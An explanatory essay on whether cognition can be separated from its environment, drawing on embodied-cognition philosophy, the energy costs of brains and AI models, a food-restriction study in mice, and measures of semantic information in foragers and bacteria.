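# Can Cognition Be Separated from Its Environment? The Ecological View of Intelligent Agents

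## What the ecological view claims

The ecological view of intelligent agents holds that understanding a system that processes information requires understanding the energy, materials, information and other agents it depends on. Biologists, psychologists, anthropologists, philosophers and roboticists have proposed versions of this view since at least the 1930s, though not all of them agree. The opposing view, which has guided much of cognitive science and artificial intelligence, treats thinking as computation and assumes that researchers can study a computation with little attention to the machine that runs it or the machine's surroundings.

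Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, gave an example that suits both camps. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his 1969 book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he describes an ant crossing a beach. The ant angles up a steep ridge of sand, detours around a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Its path, drawn on paper, is irregular and hard to describe. But the ant has only a general sense of where home lies and deals with each obstacle when it gets there, so the irregularity comes from the beach. Another small creature with a home in the same spot might well follow a similar path. Simon supposed that an ant-sized robot might too, if it had comparable legs and senses and a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle.

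An ecologically minded reader will conclude from this that nobody can explain the path by looking inside the ant. Simon drew a lesson that fits a computational view much better. If the beach accounts for most of the complexity, the ant's own contribution can be simple, and the details of its cells and molecules may be largely irrelevant to its behavior. He then replaced "ant" with "man" and proposed that human thinkers are quite simple too. To make this plausible, he set aside "glands and viscera" to consider only thought, and he counted a person's stored memories as part of the environment to which the person adapts. *From Simon's ant to machine learning* points out that the story is a parable about computation and that Simon had no interest in the physical upkeep of a nervous system.

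### The agent-environment loop

An agent is a system that takes in observations and selects actions that affect what happens next. Its environment is everything outside it that can affect it or that it can affect. The ant senses a steep rise ahead (an observation), chooses a diagonal heading (a choice) and walks (an action). Walking brings it to a new spot with different slopes and pebbles (a changed world), and the new spot determines what it senses next.

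A pocket calculator working through a fixed list of sums has no such loop, because its answer to one sum does not alter the next. An agent in a loop partly selects its own later inputs, so a record of what it did on one beach may be a poor guide to what it would do on another, even if nothing inside it has changed. The boundary between agent and environment is also disputed, as Simon's treatment of memory suggests.

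### Causal, explanatory and constitutive claims

"Cognition depends on the environment" can mean at least three things, and writers often shift between them. Suppose a student multiplies 347 by 68 with pencil and paper. She writes 2,776, writes 2,082 below it, shifted one place to the left, and adds the rows to get 23,596.

The causal claim is that cognition needs an environment in order to arise or keep running. The student needs oxygen, food, a teacher who once showed her the method and, unless she can do the calculation in her head, the paper. Hardly anyone denies this in general. In *4E Cognition*, Newen and Gallagher (2026) call the need for oxygen an uninteresting background condition when the aim is to explain thought. Causal claims become interesting when they specify how much of a resource a process needs and how soon it fails without it. Researchers can test such a claim by removing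 or varying the resource. The claim is false if the process arises or continues unimpaired without the resource.

The explanatory claim is that no one can explain, predict or measure what an agent does without describing its environment. The student starts her second row one place to the left because the columns on the page keep track of the tens, so she doesn't have to. An account of her brain that never mentioned the page would leave this out. Simon proposed a test that applies well here, which is to attribute a few simple properties to the agent and see whether they account for its behavior in the given surroundings and in similar ones. Behavior that changes a great deal when only the surroundings change would support the claim, while a description of the agent's insides that predicts its behavior well almost anywhere would count against it. The extent to which the claim holds probably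 varies from task to task.

The stronger, constitutive claim is that some parts of the body or environment are parts of the cognitive process itself. On this view, the written 2,776 is part of the student's calculating, just as a remembered 2,776 would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* uses a scone to illustrate the difference between a cause and a constituent, since baking powder and a hot oven both make the scone rise but only the baking powder is part of it.

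Evidence bears on this last claim much less directly. If the student gets stuck when someone takes the paper away, that confirms a causal dependence, but a scone also depends causally on an oven that is not part of it. Newen and Gallagher describe a strict criterion on which a feature constitutes a process only if the process could not occur without it in any possible world. A single case of the process without the feature would refute the claim. But the result depends on how one names the process. Because people can multiply in their heads, paper is not part of multiplying by this criterion, though it is trivially part of multiplying on paper.

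The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that many defenders of the constitutive claim commit a fallacy by concluding that something outside the head is part of a cognitive process because it interacts with that process. A spinning bowling ball interacts with the lane, they point out, but the spinning does not extend into the lane. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders require more than a causal link. The marks a writer makes on a page feed back into what the writer thinks next, whereas the scratching of the pencil is only an effect of writing. In the technical sense, two things are coupled when the equation for how one changes contains a term for the other, as with the numbers of predators and prey. Some theorists define constitution by two-way causal loops of this kind, and so drop the strict distinction between causes and parts.

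Robert Rupert, another critic, thinks that describing a thinker as using tools explains the same facts with less theoretical revision. An axe, for example, does not become part of the person chopping with it. If both descriptions do fit the same facts, the usual kinds of experiment cannot decide between them, and the choice depends on which makes for better science. Newen and Gallagher think the dispute cannot be resolved until the parties agree on some of its central concepts. The causal and explanatory claims can be assessed without that agreement.

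### Where the view comes from

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll gave the view its oldest technical term, *Umwelt*, the world as a given species can sense it and act on it. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, Uexküll (1934) gives the example of a tick, which picks out from everything around it butyric acid, a substance that mammals give off. An animal's environment is thus "only a piece cut out of its surroundings," and what the animal perceives and what it does together form one closed unit. In another translation of the same work, *A Stroll through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, Uexkull (1934) asks the reader to imagine a soap bubble around each creature in a meadow, filled with the perceptions that it alone knows. Uexküll rejected the idea that animals are machines, so he would have objected to Simon's robot ant. Still, anyone who wants to explain behavior by the environment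 has to know which parts of it matter to the animal, and a list of everything on the beach does not show which items matter to the ant.

The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for an action that the environment makes possible for a particular animal. His *The Theory of Affordances* (1979) explains that a surface affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, and large and rigid enough, and that it also affords sitting if it is knee-high. Gibson measures these properties relative to the animal, so a seat for an adult is not a seat for a small child. Similarly, a person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch one. Unlike Uexküll, Gibson rejected the idea that each animal lives in a private world. He wrote that the environment existed before animals and does not depend on them. More radically, he proposed that animals perceive affordances directly,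 without first registering color, size and shape and then inferring a use. Psychologists still disagree about exactly what affordances are, as the blog post *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026) acknowledges.

Gregory Bateson, an anthropologist who took part in the early meetings on cybernetics (the study of control and communication), asked whether a blind man's sensory system ends at his hand, at the tip of his stick, or somewhere in between. The question seems to be about what the system consists of, but Bateson's discussion of a similar case is about explanation. *Bateson on thinking relatively* (Cole, 2018) reproduces a passage in which he explains how an axe moves as a man cuts down a tree. Bateson follows a series of differences from the cut in the tree to the man's retina, then through his nervous system and muscles to the axe, and back to the tree. An explanation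 that stopped at the skin would leave out half of this circuit, but including the axe in the explanation does not settle whether it is part of the man's mind.

Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela started from living cells and in 1972 arrived at the concept of *autopoiesis*, or self-production. According to *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025), a living system can recreate itself by arranging and assembling its parts, and it even makes some of them. A bacterium, for example, maintains itself by taking in material across its boundary and turning it into more bacterium. Some of Varela's successors regard cognition as an enriched form of the same activity, with no sharp division between staying alive and having a mind. This is the most demanding of the five ideas because it ties thinking to self-maintenance, which a chess program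 does not perform.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks brought the argument into engineering. Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute built between 1966 and 1972, constructed a symbolic model of the room from camera images, used the model to plan and only then moved. Some of its tasks took days. Brooks instead wired sensors directly to simple behaviors. His robot Allen had three behaviors, avoiding obstacles, wandering and heading for a target, which competed for control from moment to moment. Brooks's slogan was that such a robot can "use the world as its own model." The robots did much better than Shakey in cluttered rooms, and Brooks's ideas later influenced robot vacuum cleaners.

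Critics argue that the signals one behavior sends to stop another look much like representations, and that no one can use the world as a model of things that are not in it, such as unicorns or the result of sawing through a tree that is still standing. In a passage quoted in the historical study *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks remarked that people often criticized his paper for advocating no representation at all. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, accepts that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but denies that this takes a robot, since an operating system or a database can serve as the environment. If that is correct, an agent can depend heavily on its surroundings without having arms or legs.

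### Embodied, embedded, extended, enactive

Since about 2006, philosophers have grouped many of these ideas under the label "4E cognition." Newen and Gallagher define the four terms roughly as follows.

- Embodied: bodily features outside the brain, such as posture or the position of the eyes, are part of what makes up a cognitive process. (A weaker version mentions only the brain areas for sensing and movement.)
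- Embedded: a cognitive process depends causally on things outside the agent.
- Extended: things outside the agent, such as tools, are part of what makes up a cognitive process.
- Enactive: the agent's abilities or dispositions to act are part of what makes up a cognitive process.

Of the four labels (embodied, embedded, extended and enactive), only "embedded" is limited to the causal claim. Newen and Gallagher apply all four to a blind person with a white cane. The length of the person's arm matters to how they navigate, and with a shorter arm they would have to relearn the skill (embodied). Raised markings on pavements and in stations help them navigate (embedded). The cane is essential to this way of getting around (extended), and using it changes which actions the surroundings make possible (enactive).

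In practice, writers often use these terms more loosely. Many use "embodied" for the whole group, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry, *Embodied Cognition* (2011), counted cognition as embodied if the body beyond the brain plays "a significant causal or physically constitutive role." A finding that supports embodied cognition in that sense may therefore support only the weaker claim that the body plays a causal role.

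### Why separation looks possible

Functionalism is the view that a mind is defined by its pattern of information processing, whatever carries it out. For a functionalist, a state is the belief that it is raining because of its typical causes and effects. Drops on the window tend to produce it, and together with a wish to stay dry, it leads a person to pick up an umbrella. Any state that played the same role would be the same belief, whether it was realized in neurons or transistors.

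Philosophers call this multiple realizability, and software makes it easy to believe. The same chess program can run on a phone and a laptop and choose the same moves on both. The position and the program explain why it gave up a bishop, and the chip hardly matters. If minds are like that, one could in principle study, copy or move a mind without its original body.

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) hypothesized that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." Such a system contains physical patterns (symbols) combined into larger structures, along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those structures. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough system of this kind can be organized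 to show general intelligence. Because a physical symbol system is an instance of a universal machine, a general-purpose computer should be able to show general intelligence too. Newell and Simon made this an empirical claim, which could be false. Neural networks, the ancestors of today's language models, cast doubt on the "necessary" part because they compute with weighted connections and no explicit symbols or rules, though engineers usually run them on ordinary digital computers.

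Multiple realizability is compatible with the causal claim, because a program that can run on many machines still needs one of them, and that machine needs power. A program that doesn't depend on particular hardware can still depend on its surroundings. Newell and Simon's own definitions refer to the world outside the system. They say a symbol structure designates an object if the system can use the structure to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object, and their account of general intelligence includes behavior "adaptive to the demands of the environment." A functionalist can accept the explanatory claim too, as Simon did with his ant.

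Functionalism can even support one form of the constitutive claim. If only function matters, a notebook that does the job of a memory arguably counts as one, which is the core of the argument for extended minds. But the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro has pointed out that this argument is hard to reconcile with embodied cognition, because it treats the material as irrelevant, while many embodied theorists consider the particular body central.

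## What thinking costs in energy

Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit must release heat of at least *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. Erasing a bit means setting it to a fixed state, say 0, whether it held 0 or 1 before. Two possible states become one, so the entropy of the memory falls by *k* ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, which at temperature *T* means absorbing at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

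The bound depends only on temperature, so at a given temperature it is the same for neurons and silicon. It applies to erasing information, not to computing as such. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a machine could in principle compute without erasing anything if it kept enough of a record to run every step backward. But a machine with finite memory eventually has to clear that record. Landauer's bound therefore supports the general causal claim that anything with a limited memory needs energy to keep thinking.

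### Why brains and chips spend far more

The human brain makes up less than 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of the energy a person gets from food, according to *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2022). For someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day, this comes to roughly 20 watts. Most of it is used to pump ions, which are charged atoms. A neuron signals by letting ions, mainly sodium, flow in through its membrane, and then has to pump them out again. Pumping out three sodium ions takes one molecule of ATP, the cell's energy carrier. In gray matter, the currents that excite neurons at synapses account for about 57% of the energy used in electrical signaling, and the spikes that neurons fire account for about 23%.

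One ATP molecule yields roughly 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules in a cell, more than 25 times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Padamsey and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron at rest uses about 500 million ATP molecules a second, enough in principle to erase more than 10 billion bits.

Some of the excess energy goes toward making neural signals reliable. *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission* (Barta and Kostal, 2024) simulated a patch of cortex with 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons. When many neurons share the same input, its random fluctuations push them all the same way, so adding up their activity does not average out the errors. Feedback from inhibitory neurons makes the errors less alike, but the network then needs stronger input to reach the same level of activity, which uses more ATP. The network carried the most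 information per unit of ATP at an intermediate strength of feedback, not at the strength that used the least ATP.

Computer chips are even further from the minimum. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the energy that the language model Qwen 3 32B used on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. At best it took 0.15 joules to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. Even if every token required erasing all 16 bits of each of the model's 32 billion parameters, Landauer's minimum would be about 1.5 billionths of a joule. The chip uses around a hundred million times as much. A major reason is the energy needed to move data. Yang and Armour (2026) explain in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* that each step in generating text has to access the model's parameters and a stored record of the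 text so far.

### What a food shortage does to a mouse's vision

If cognition only needed a minimum supply of energy, a moderate shortage that stayed above that minimum should not affect perception. Padamsey and colleagues tested something close to this in male mice. They let one group eat freely and restricted the other group's food for two to three weeks, until those mice weighed 15% less. They then recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, while the awake mice watched films and moving stripes.

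Before the recordings, both groups ate until they were full, because the team wanted to separate the effect of weeks of scarcity from that of hunger. Hunger changes blood sugar and stress hormones and can make the brain respond differently to food, and any of these might affect vision. After the meal, the restricted mice did not differ significantly from the others in glucose, ketones, adrenaline or corticosterone.

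The excitatory currents flowing into each neuron were 29% smaller in the restricted mice, which implies that the neurons spent 29% less ATP on pumping the ions back out. To check this, the team blocked ATP production in mice with a fluorescent ATP sensor in their neurons, and found that the remaining supply drained more slowly in the restricted mice. Yet their neurons fired as often as those of well-fed mice. Each receptor channel passed less current, but the cells' electrical resistance was 22% higher, so a given current changed the voltage more. The resting voltage was also 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold for firing.

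This made the neurons somewhat less precise. Higher resistance also magnifies random fluctuations in voltage, and these more easily set off a spike when the voltage is close to the threshold. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at one preferred angle. In the restricted mice this tuning was 32% broader, meaning that the neurons responded relatively more to other angles. A simple model based on the extra voltage noise predicted that the tuning would broaden by 36%. A decoding program could still use the neurons' activity to tell an outdoor film from one of the home cage, but it was worse at telling apart similar scenes from the same film.

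The team also tested behavior, using a water maze in which a hidden platform lay in front of stripes at a particular angle. The 13 control and 15 restricted mice learned the task equally well. When the right and wrong stripes differed by 10°, the restricted mice did as well as the controls. At 7.5° they did significantly worse, and at 5°, where both groups struggled, the difference was not significant. The behavioral evidence that restricted mice saw less precisely therefore comes largely from the 7.5° test and is weaker than the evidence from their neurons.

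The cause seems to be low leptin, a hormone that fat cells release in proportion to body fat. The restricted mice had less of it whether or not they had just eaten. Ten days of extra leptin returned tuning and decoding to control levels in restricted mice, though only five received it. Several days of free feeding, during which the mice regained their weight, also restored their tuning. Since the sated mice had normal blood glucose, their neurons were probably not failing for lack of fuel. Low leptin, a sign of low energy reserves, had apparently shifted them into a way of working that used less energy.

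Fruit flies make a similar trade. In earlier experiments that Padamsey and colleagues cite, food deprivation shut down the neural pathways that flies need for long-term memory. Switching the pathways back on let the flies form memories again, but fewer survived.

In a follow-up, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024) added female mice. The researchers had to cut females' food by 39% to make them lose 15% of their weight, compared with 27% for males. Leptin fell by 72% in males and 28% in females. Energy use in the visual cortex, this time measured with the ATP sensor, fell by 24% in males and 12% in females. Orientation selectivity, a measure of how strongly neurons favor one angle, fell by 27% in males and 13% in females. None of these changes was statistically significant in females. In darkness, food restriction did not change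 energy use in either sex, so the males saved energy on processing what they saw.

This fits the leptin explanation, because females' leptin fell less and they kept more of their precision. But the follow-up reused the males' ATP and tuning data from the 2022 work, so it does not independently replicate that work. A significant result in males and a nonsignificant one in females also does not establish that the sexes differ. Padamsey and colleagues acknowledge that a direct comparison would take several times as many animals. Only three of their ten measures gave reasonable support for no effect in females, so females may well have had a smaller version of the same response.

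### What a power shortage does to an AI model

Scarcity affects a language model quite differently. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026) gives a figure of 943 joules for one answer from Gemma 3 12B, a model that can interpret images, on a small computer of the kind used in robots. At that rate, a 50 watt-hour battery would run out most of the way through the 191st answer. The falling charge would not make the earlier answers any vaguer.

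A shortage can also slow a model down. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, limited the power available to two GPUs while a model called Qwen3.8-27B worked on mathematics problems. With a limit of anywhere from 400 to 600 watts per GPU, it produced about 48 tokens a second. At 300 watts its speed fell by a factor of 3.1. Because the whole machine drew only about a fifth less power while running so much more slowly, the energy per token rose to 2.5 times what it had been at 400 watts. The mice had saved energy under scarcity, whereas this machine used more for the same work. (When the machine was handling a stream of requests instead, the 300-watt limit did save about 4%.)

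Neither kind of shortage changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Digital circuits treat one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, so a small change in the power supply normally doesn't affect the result, while a large one makes the machine fail. The neurons' voltages, by contrast, varied continuously, and a shift of a few millivolts changed which sights made them fire.

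### What an AI answer costs

The energy an AI model needs can still affect its output, because people decide how much to use. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, or about 860 joules, including energy for idle backup machines and cooling. They also cite 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, a figure that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published without explaining what it covered. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* that ordinary queries to large models use similar amounts of energy, and that queries requiring long reasoning use about 13 times as much.

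| Task | Energy | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply, Qwen 3 32B | 95 J (0.03 Wh) | Measured, GPU only, many requests at once | Chung and colleagues |
| Median Gemini text prompt | 860 J (0.24 Wh) | Measured, including data-center overhead | Elsworth and colleagues |
| Ordinary query, large model | 1,100 J (0.31 Wh) | Estimated, including data-center overhead | Oviedo and colleagues |
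| Reasoning answer, Qwen 3 32B | 2,192 J (0.61 Wh) | Measured, GPU only, many requests at once | Chung and colleagues |
| Long reasoning query, large model | 14,000 J (3.91 Wh) | Estimated, including data-center overhead | Oviedo and colleagues |
| Competition mathematics problem, Qwen3.8-27B | 313,000 J (87 Wh) | Measured, whole server, one at a time | Luo and colleagues |
| Software task, Qwen3.8-27B | 2,989,000 J (830 Wh) | Measured, whole server, one at a time | Luo and colleagues |

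At 20 watts, a human brain uses 95 joules in about five seconds and 313,000 joules in a little over four hours. The last two figures in the table are so high partly because a single task was using the whole server. The same machine used about 30 joules per token on a mathematics problem but only 0.92 when answering 16 chat requests a second, because the requests could share each pass through the model's parameters. The energy needed for an answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the model, and can't be calculated from the model alone.

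### How cost changes the answer

Models can save energy by storing and processing numbers with fewer bits. Yang and Armour compared 16-bit and 8-bit versions of the same models in 28 pairs. The 8-bit versions used 27% less energy on average, close to the 29% that the mice saved. The models' test scores fell by a median of only 0.15 points, and the average change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But general tests might miss a loss like that of the mice, which appeared only in fine discriminations. The energy saving depends on how many requests a model processes at once. Chung and colleagues found that 8-bit versions used more energy in all seven comparisons with just 8 to 16 requests at a time, partly because converting between number formats adds work.

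Limits on reasoning have a much larger effect. Many models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can turn this off. In 44 comparisons of the same weights with reasoning on and off, Yang and Armour found that reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points, although eight scores fell. Some of them fell because of the cap on output length. An answer counted as wrong if the model reached the cap before giving it, and reasoning raised the share of outputs that reached the cap from 3% to 17%. The cap also affected how models ranked. When Yang and Armour reran four models with different caps, DeepSeek-V4-Flash came last on a mathematics competition at 32,000 tokens and first at the highest cap.

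*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) proposes comparing reasoning limits by correct answers per joule. This standard is harsh because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If reasoning uses 3.7 times as much energy, it can come out ahead only for a model that answers fewer than 27% of questions correctly without it. Yang and Armour avoid such ratios because they can favor models that use little energy but are not very capable.

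### Is energy only a background condition?

A functionalist can treat energy as a background condition, like oxygen, and for today's language models this is mostly right. Someone who knows a model's weights, prompt and settings can in principle work out its answer without knowing the battery's charge, provided the battery doesn't run out. The need to save energy may explain why an engineer chose 8-bit numbers or a cap of 32,000 tokens, but a description of the computation only has to include the choice, not the reason for it.

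The mice fit this picture much less well. Two male mice with full stomachs can look at the same stripes, and their neurons will respond differently if one has been short of food for weeks. An account of the visual cortex that left out the body's reserves would predict the wrong tuning for one of them. This supports the explanatory claim, at least for male mice, one area of the brain and a 15% loss of weight. (Padamsey and colleagues think milder restriction might even improve information processing.) The finding also makes the causal claim more informative, because it shows how much precision the neurons lose when food is short and by what mechanism.

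I don't think the constitutive claim gains much, however.

The leptin experiment is the best evidence that energy reserves matter, but it also suggests that the cortex responds to a signal about energy and not to the energy itself. A functionalist can add leptin to the list of inputs, and a simulated mouse brain could represent it as a number without any fat to produce it. Defenders of embodied cognition might reply that this number would be arbitrary, since nothing in the simulation can starve. The risk of starvation may well explain why the mechanism evolved, but it does not make fat a part of seeing. An engineer could program a phone to switch to a less precise model whenever its battery ran low. The battery level would then help to explain the phone's answers, but few people would conclude that the battery was part of the phone's reasoning.

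## Information an agent needs to stay alive

An agent that gathers its own energy needs information to find it. A bird that has hidden seeds around a forest remembers where they are, and without that memory it could starve a few meters from its food. Its brain also holds information about the forest that doesn't affect whether it survives the winter. Standard information theory doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of information.

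Claude Shannon, who founded the theory in 1948, measured information by the uncertainty it removes. One bit settles a question that has two equally likely answers. If food is equally likely to be in either of two places, and an animal's memory always matches the right one, the memory and the food share one bit of *mutual information*. For a system *X* and an environment *Y*, the formula is

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*,*y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*,*y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

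Here *p*(*x*,*y*) is the probability of finding the system in state *x* and the environment in state *y*, and *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*) is what that probability would be if the two were unrelated. The formula measures only correlation. It is symmetric, so the food carries as much information about the memory as the memory does about the food. Shannon was studying how to transmit messages accurately, and he deliberately set their meaning aside.

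In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) wanted to define *semantic information*, meaning information that is significant for the system itself. They imagine a system with one bit of information about where its food is and 1,000 bits about things that don't affect it. The system has 1,001 bits of mutual information with its environment, but only one of them matters to it.

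Economists usually judge the significance of information by a goal. For example, news about tomorrow's share prices is valuable to a trader who wants to make money. But an outside observer supplies that goal, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted one that came from the system itself. Some philosophers of biology base significance on evolution instead. On this account, a small black spot in a frog's field of view means a fly because frogs that snapped at such spots ate more flies and left more offspring. This approach excludes anything without an evolutionary past, such as an organism designed in a laboratory. Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose continued existence as the goal because any system can continue to exist to a greater or lesser degree.

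### Scrambling what a system knows

To apply their definition, a researcher first divides the world into a system and its environment, then chooses a length of time and a range of starting situations. She also chooses a *viability function*, a numerical measure of how well the system keeps itself in existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mostly use negative entropy, which is high if the system stays within a narrow range of states and low if it could be in almost any state. They acknowledge that a person who somehow turned into a rhinoceros would count as having survived by this measure, because humans and rhinoceroses both have low entropy. Alternatives to negative entropy include the system's expected lifetime and the probability that it is in a state in which it can keep itself going.

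The researcher then breaks the correlations between system and environment, leaves everything else as it was, and works out how viable the system would be at the end of the chosen period. The *value of information* is the viability the system actually has minus the viability it has after scrambling. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give three examples:

- Rocks in fields, over a year. Swapping rocks between fields does not make them crumble any sooner, so the value of information is very low.
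- Hurricanes over the Caribbean, over an hour. A hurricane moved to another patch of warm ocean under cool air will last about as long as before. It needs energy from its surroundings, but it makes little use of information about them.
- Birds that have hidden food in a forest, over a year. A bird moved to a random forest can't find its food and is more likely to die, so the value of information is high.

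Moving the bird destroys all of its information about the forest, including the information it doesn't need. To find out how much the bird needs, the researcher scrambles only some of the information by treating certain states of the environment as if they were the same. She looks for the scrambling that removes the most information without changing viability. The information that remains is the *amount of semantic information*, and its share of the original total is the *semantic efficiency*.

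Kolchinsky and Wolpert calculate how much information a simulated agent needs to survive in a row of five positions. The agent starts in the middle and knows which position holds the food, which amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information. But it can eat food that is one position away, so it doesn't have to move if the food is at position 2, 3 or 4. It only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. That takes 1.37 bits, so the agent's semantic efficiency, the fraction of its information that it needs to survive, is about 0.6.

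The amount of information an agent has can differ enormously from its value to the agent. In another example, a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places, and the agent only has time to visit one. One bit of information, the hamburger's location, would gain the agent an extra half a million joules on average. The minimum energy needed to acquire that bit equals Landauer's minimum for erasing one, so at body temperature the gain could be about 10²⁶ times that minimum. The value of information can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better without the information.

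### A forager with a faulty sensor

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the definition to a simulated forager. The forager moves around a square field at constant speed, burning fuel, and dies when its tank is empty. Food appears at random places and decays after a while. The forager collects any food within a radius *r* and senses food within a larger radius *R*. When it senses food, it turns toward it and moves in a straight line until it collects something. Its viability is its expected lifetime.

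The team reduced the forager's information by adding noise to its sensor. At a noise level *η* between 0 and 1, the forager chooses a random heading within 180° × *η* on either side of the true direction. Each detection narrows the possible headings to a fraction *η* of the full circle, providing log₂(1/*η*) bits. The sensor provides no bits at *η* = 1, where the heading is completely random, and 3 bits at *η* = 1/8, where the heading is within 22.5° of the true direction. Halving the noise always adds one bit, so a perfect sensor would provide infinitely many.

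The forager needs only a few of these bits, because it can collect food without heading straight for it. If food lies at the edge of sensing range, a forager whose heading is off by an angle *θ* passes within *R* sin *θ* of it. This is close enough if *R* sin *θ* is no more than *r*, so the critical noise level satisfies sin(π*η*) = *r*/*R*. In the main simulations *R* was four times *r*, so the forager could be off by up to 14.5°, which corresponds to *η* = 0.080, or 3.6 bits. The 3-bit forager falls just short of this and will miss about 36% of the food that it first senses at the edge of its range. After each miss, it continues in the wrong direction until it happens to run into something else.

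Sowinski and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. Above 3.6 bits of information, the expected lifetime stayed almost level, because more accuracy only slightly shortened the path to the food. Lifetimes on this plateau averaged about 750 time steps, or 15 times as long as a full tank would last. Below 3.6 bits, lifetimes fell, and each lost bit shortened them most near the threshold. By their formula, a forager with a completely random sensor would survive for only about 0.8 times as long as a full tank would last.

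The threshold did not depend on how fast the forager moved or burned fuel, and it was the same for four different search strategies. The information's value did depend on the surroundings, because a forager can live more or less indefinitely on random headings if food is plentiful enough for its speed and fuel use. Inspecting the sensor alone would not show how much the forager's life depends on it, which supports the explanatory claim.

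In *Semantic Information in MC*, Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar result with a simulated bacterium, which they considered more realistic than the forager. The amount of information the bacterium could use to improve its chances of survival depended heavily on conditions in the environment. The bacterium starves after 20 steps without food. At each step, it counts the nutrients on its own square of a grid and the eight squares around it. If the count has fallen since the last step, or is zero, it moves in a random direction. Otherwise it keeps going.

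### *E. coli* climbing a gradient

Biologists have measured how a real bacterium uses information in a similar task. *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by tumbles that point it in a random direction. As it swims, it compares the present concentration of an attractive chemical with that of a few moments ago, because it is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably. If the concentration is rising, it tends to put off the next tumble, so it drifts up the gradient.

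The signal that guides the cell is the rate at which the logarithm of the concentration changes. In a steady gradient, this rate equals the gradient's steepness, *g*, times the cell's velocity up the gradient. The cell's own motion therefore creates the signal, and a cell that stayed still would receive none.

This makes the information hard to measure. The mutual information between a cell's swimming and its signal is above zero even if the cell ignores the chemical, simply because swimming changes the signal. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, therefore counted only the information that flows from the signal to the behavior. They proved that this flow limits how fast a cell can climb:

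*v*_d / *v*₀ ≤ *F* √(*İ* ln 2 / (12 *D*_r))

Here *v*_d is the average speed up the gradient, *v*₀ is the speed during a run, and *İ* is the information rate in bits per second. *D*_r measures how quickly random jostling turns the cell off course, and *F* is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the cell's pattern of runs and tumbles. For a typical cell, *F* was 0.53. Because of the square root, a cell needs four times the information rate to double its maximum average speed up the gradient.

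To estimate the information rate, the team stuck cells to glass and used fluorescence to track an enzyme near the start of the signaling pathway. They measured how strongly the enzyme responded to small changes in the attractant and how much it fluctuated when the attractant level was constant. They also tracked free-swimming cells to learn what signals their motion would produce. These measurements gave a rate of 0.22 × *g*² bits per second, with *g* measured per millimeter.

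In one of the experiments *g* was 0.2 per millimeter, so the concentration rose by about 22% over each millimeter. The cells then acquire 0.22 × *g*², or about 0.009 bits per second, which is roughly one bit every two minutes. A yes-or-no guess that is right 55.5% of the time carries about the same 0.009 bits. Deciding reliably before each tumble whether conditions are getting better or worse would take about one bit per second. Even so, Mattingly and colleagues measured a drift speed of 4.30 × *g*, or 0.86 micrometers per second, which is nearly 4% of the run speed. This was 66% of the maximum speed that the bound allows for the information the cells had.

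That 66% is a ratio of speeds. Because speed rises with the square root of information, an ideal cell could have climbed as fast with about 44% of the information.

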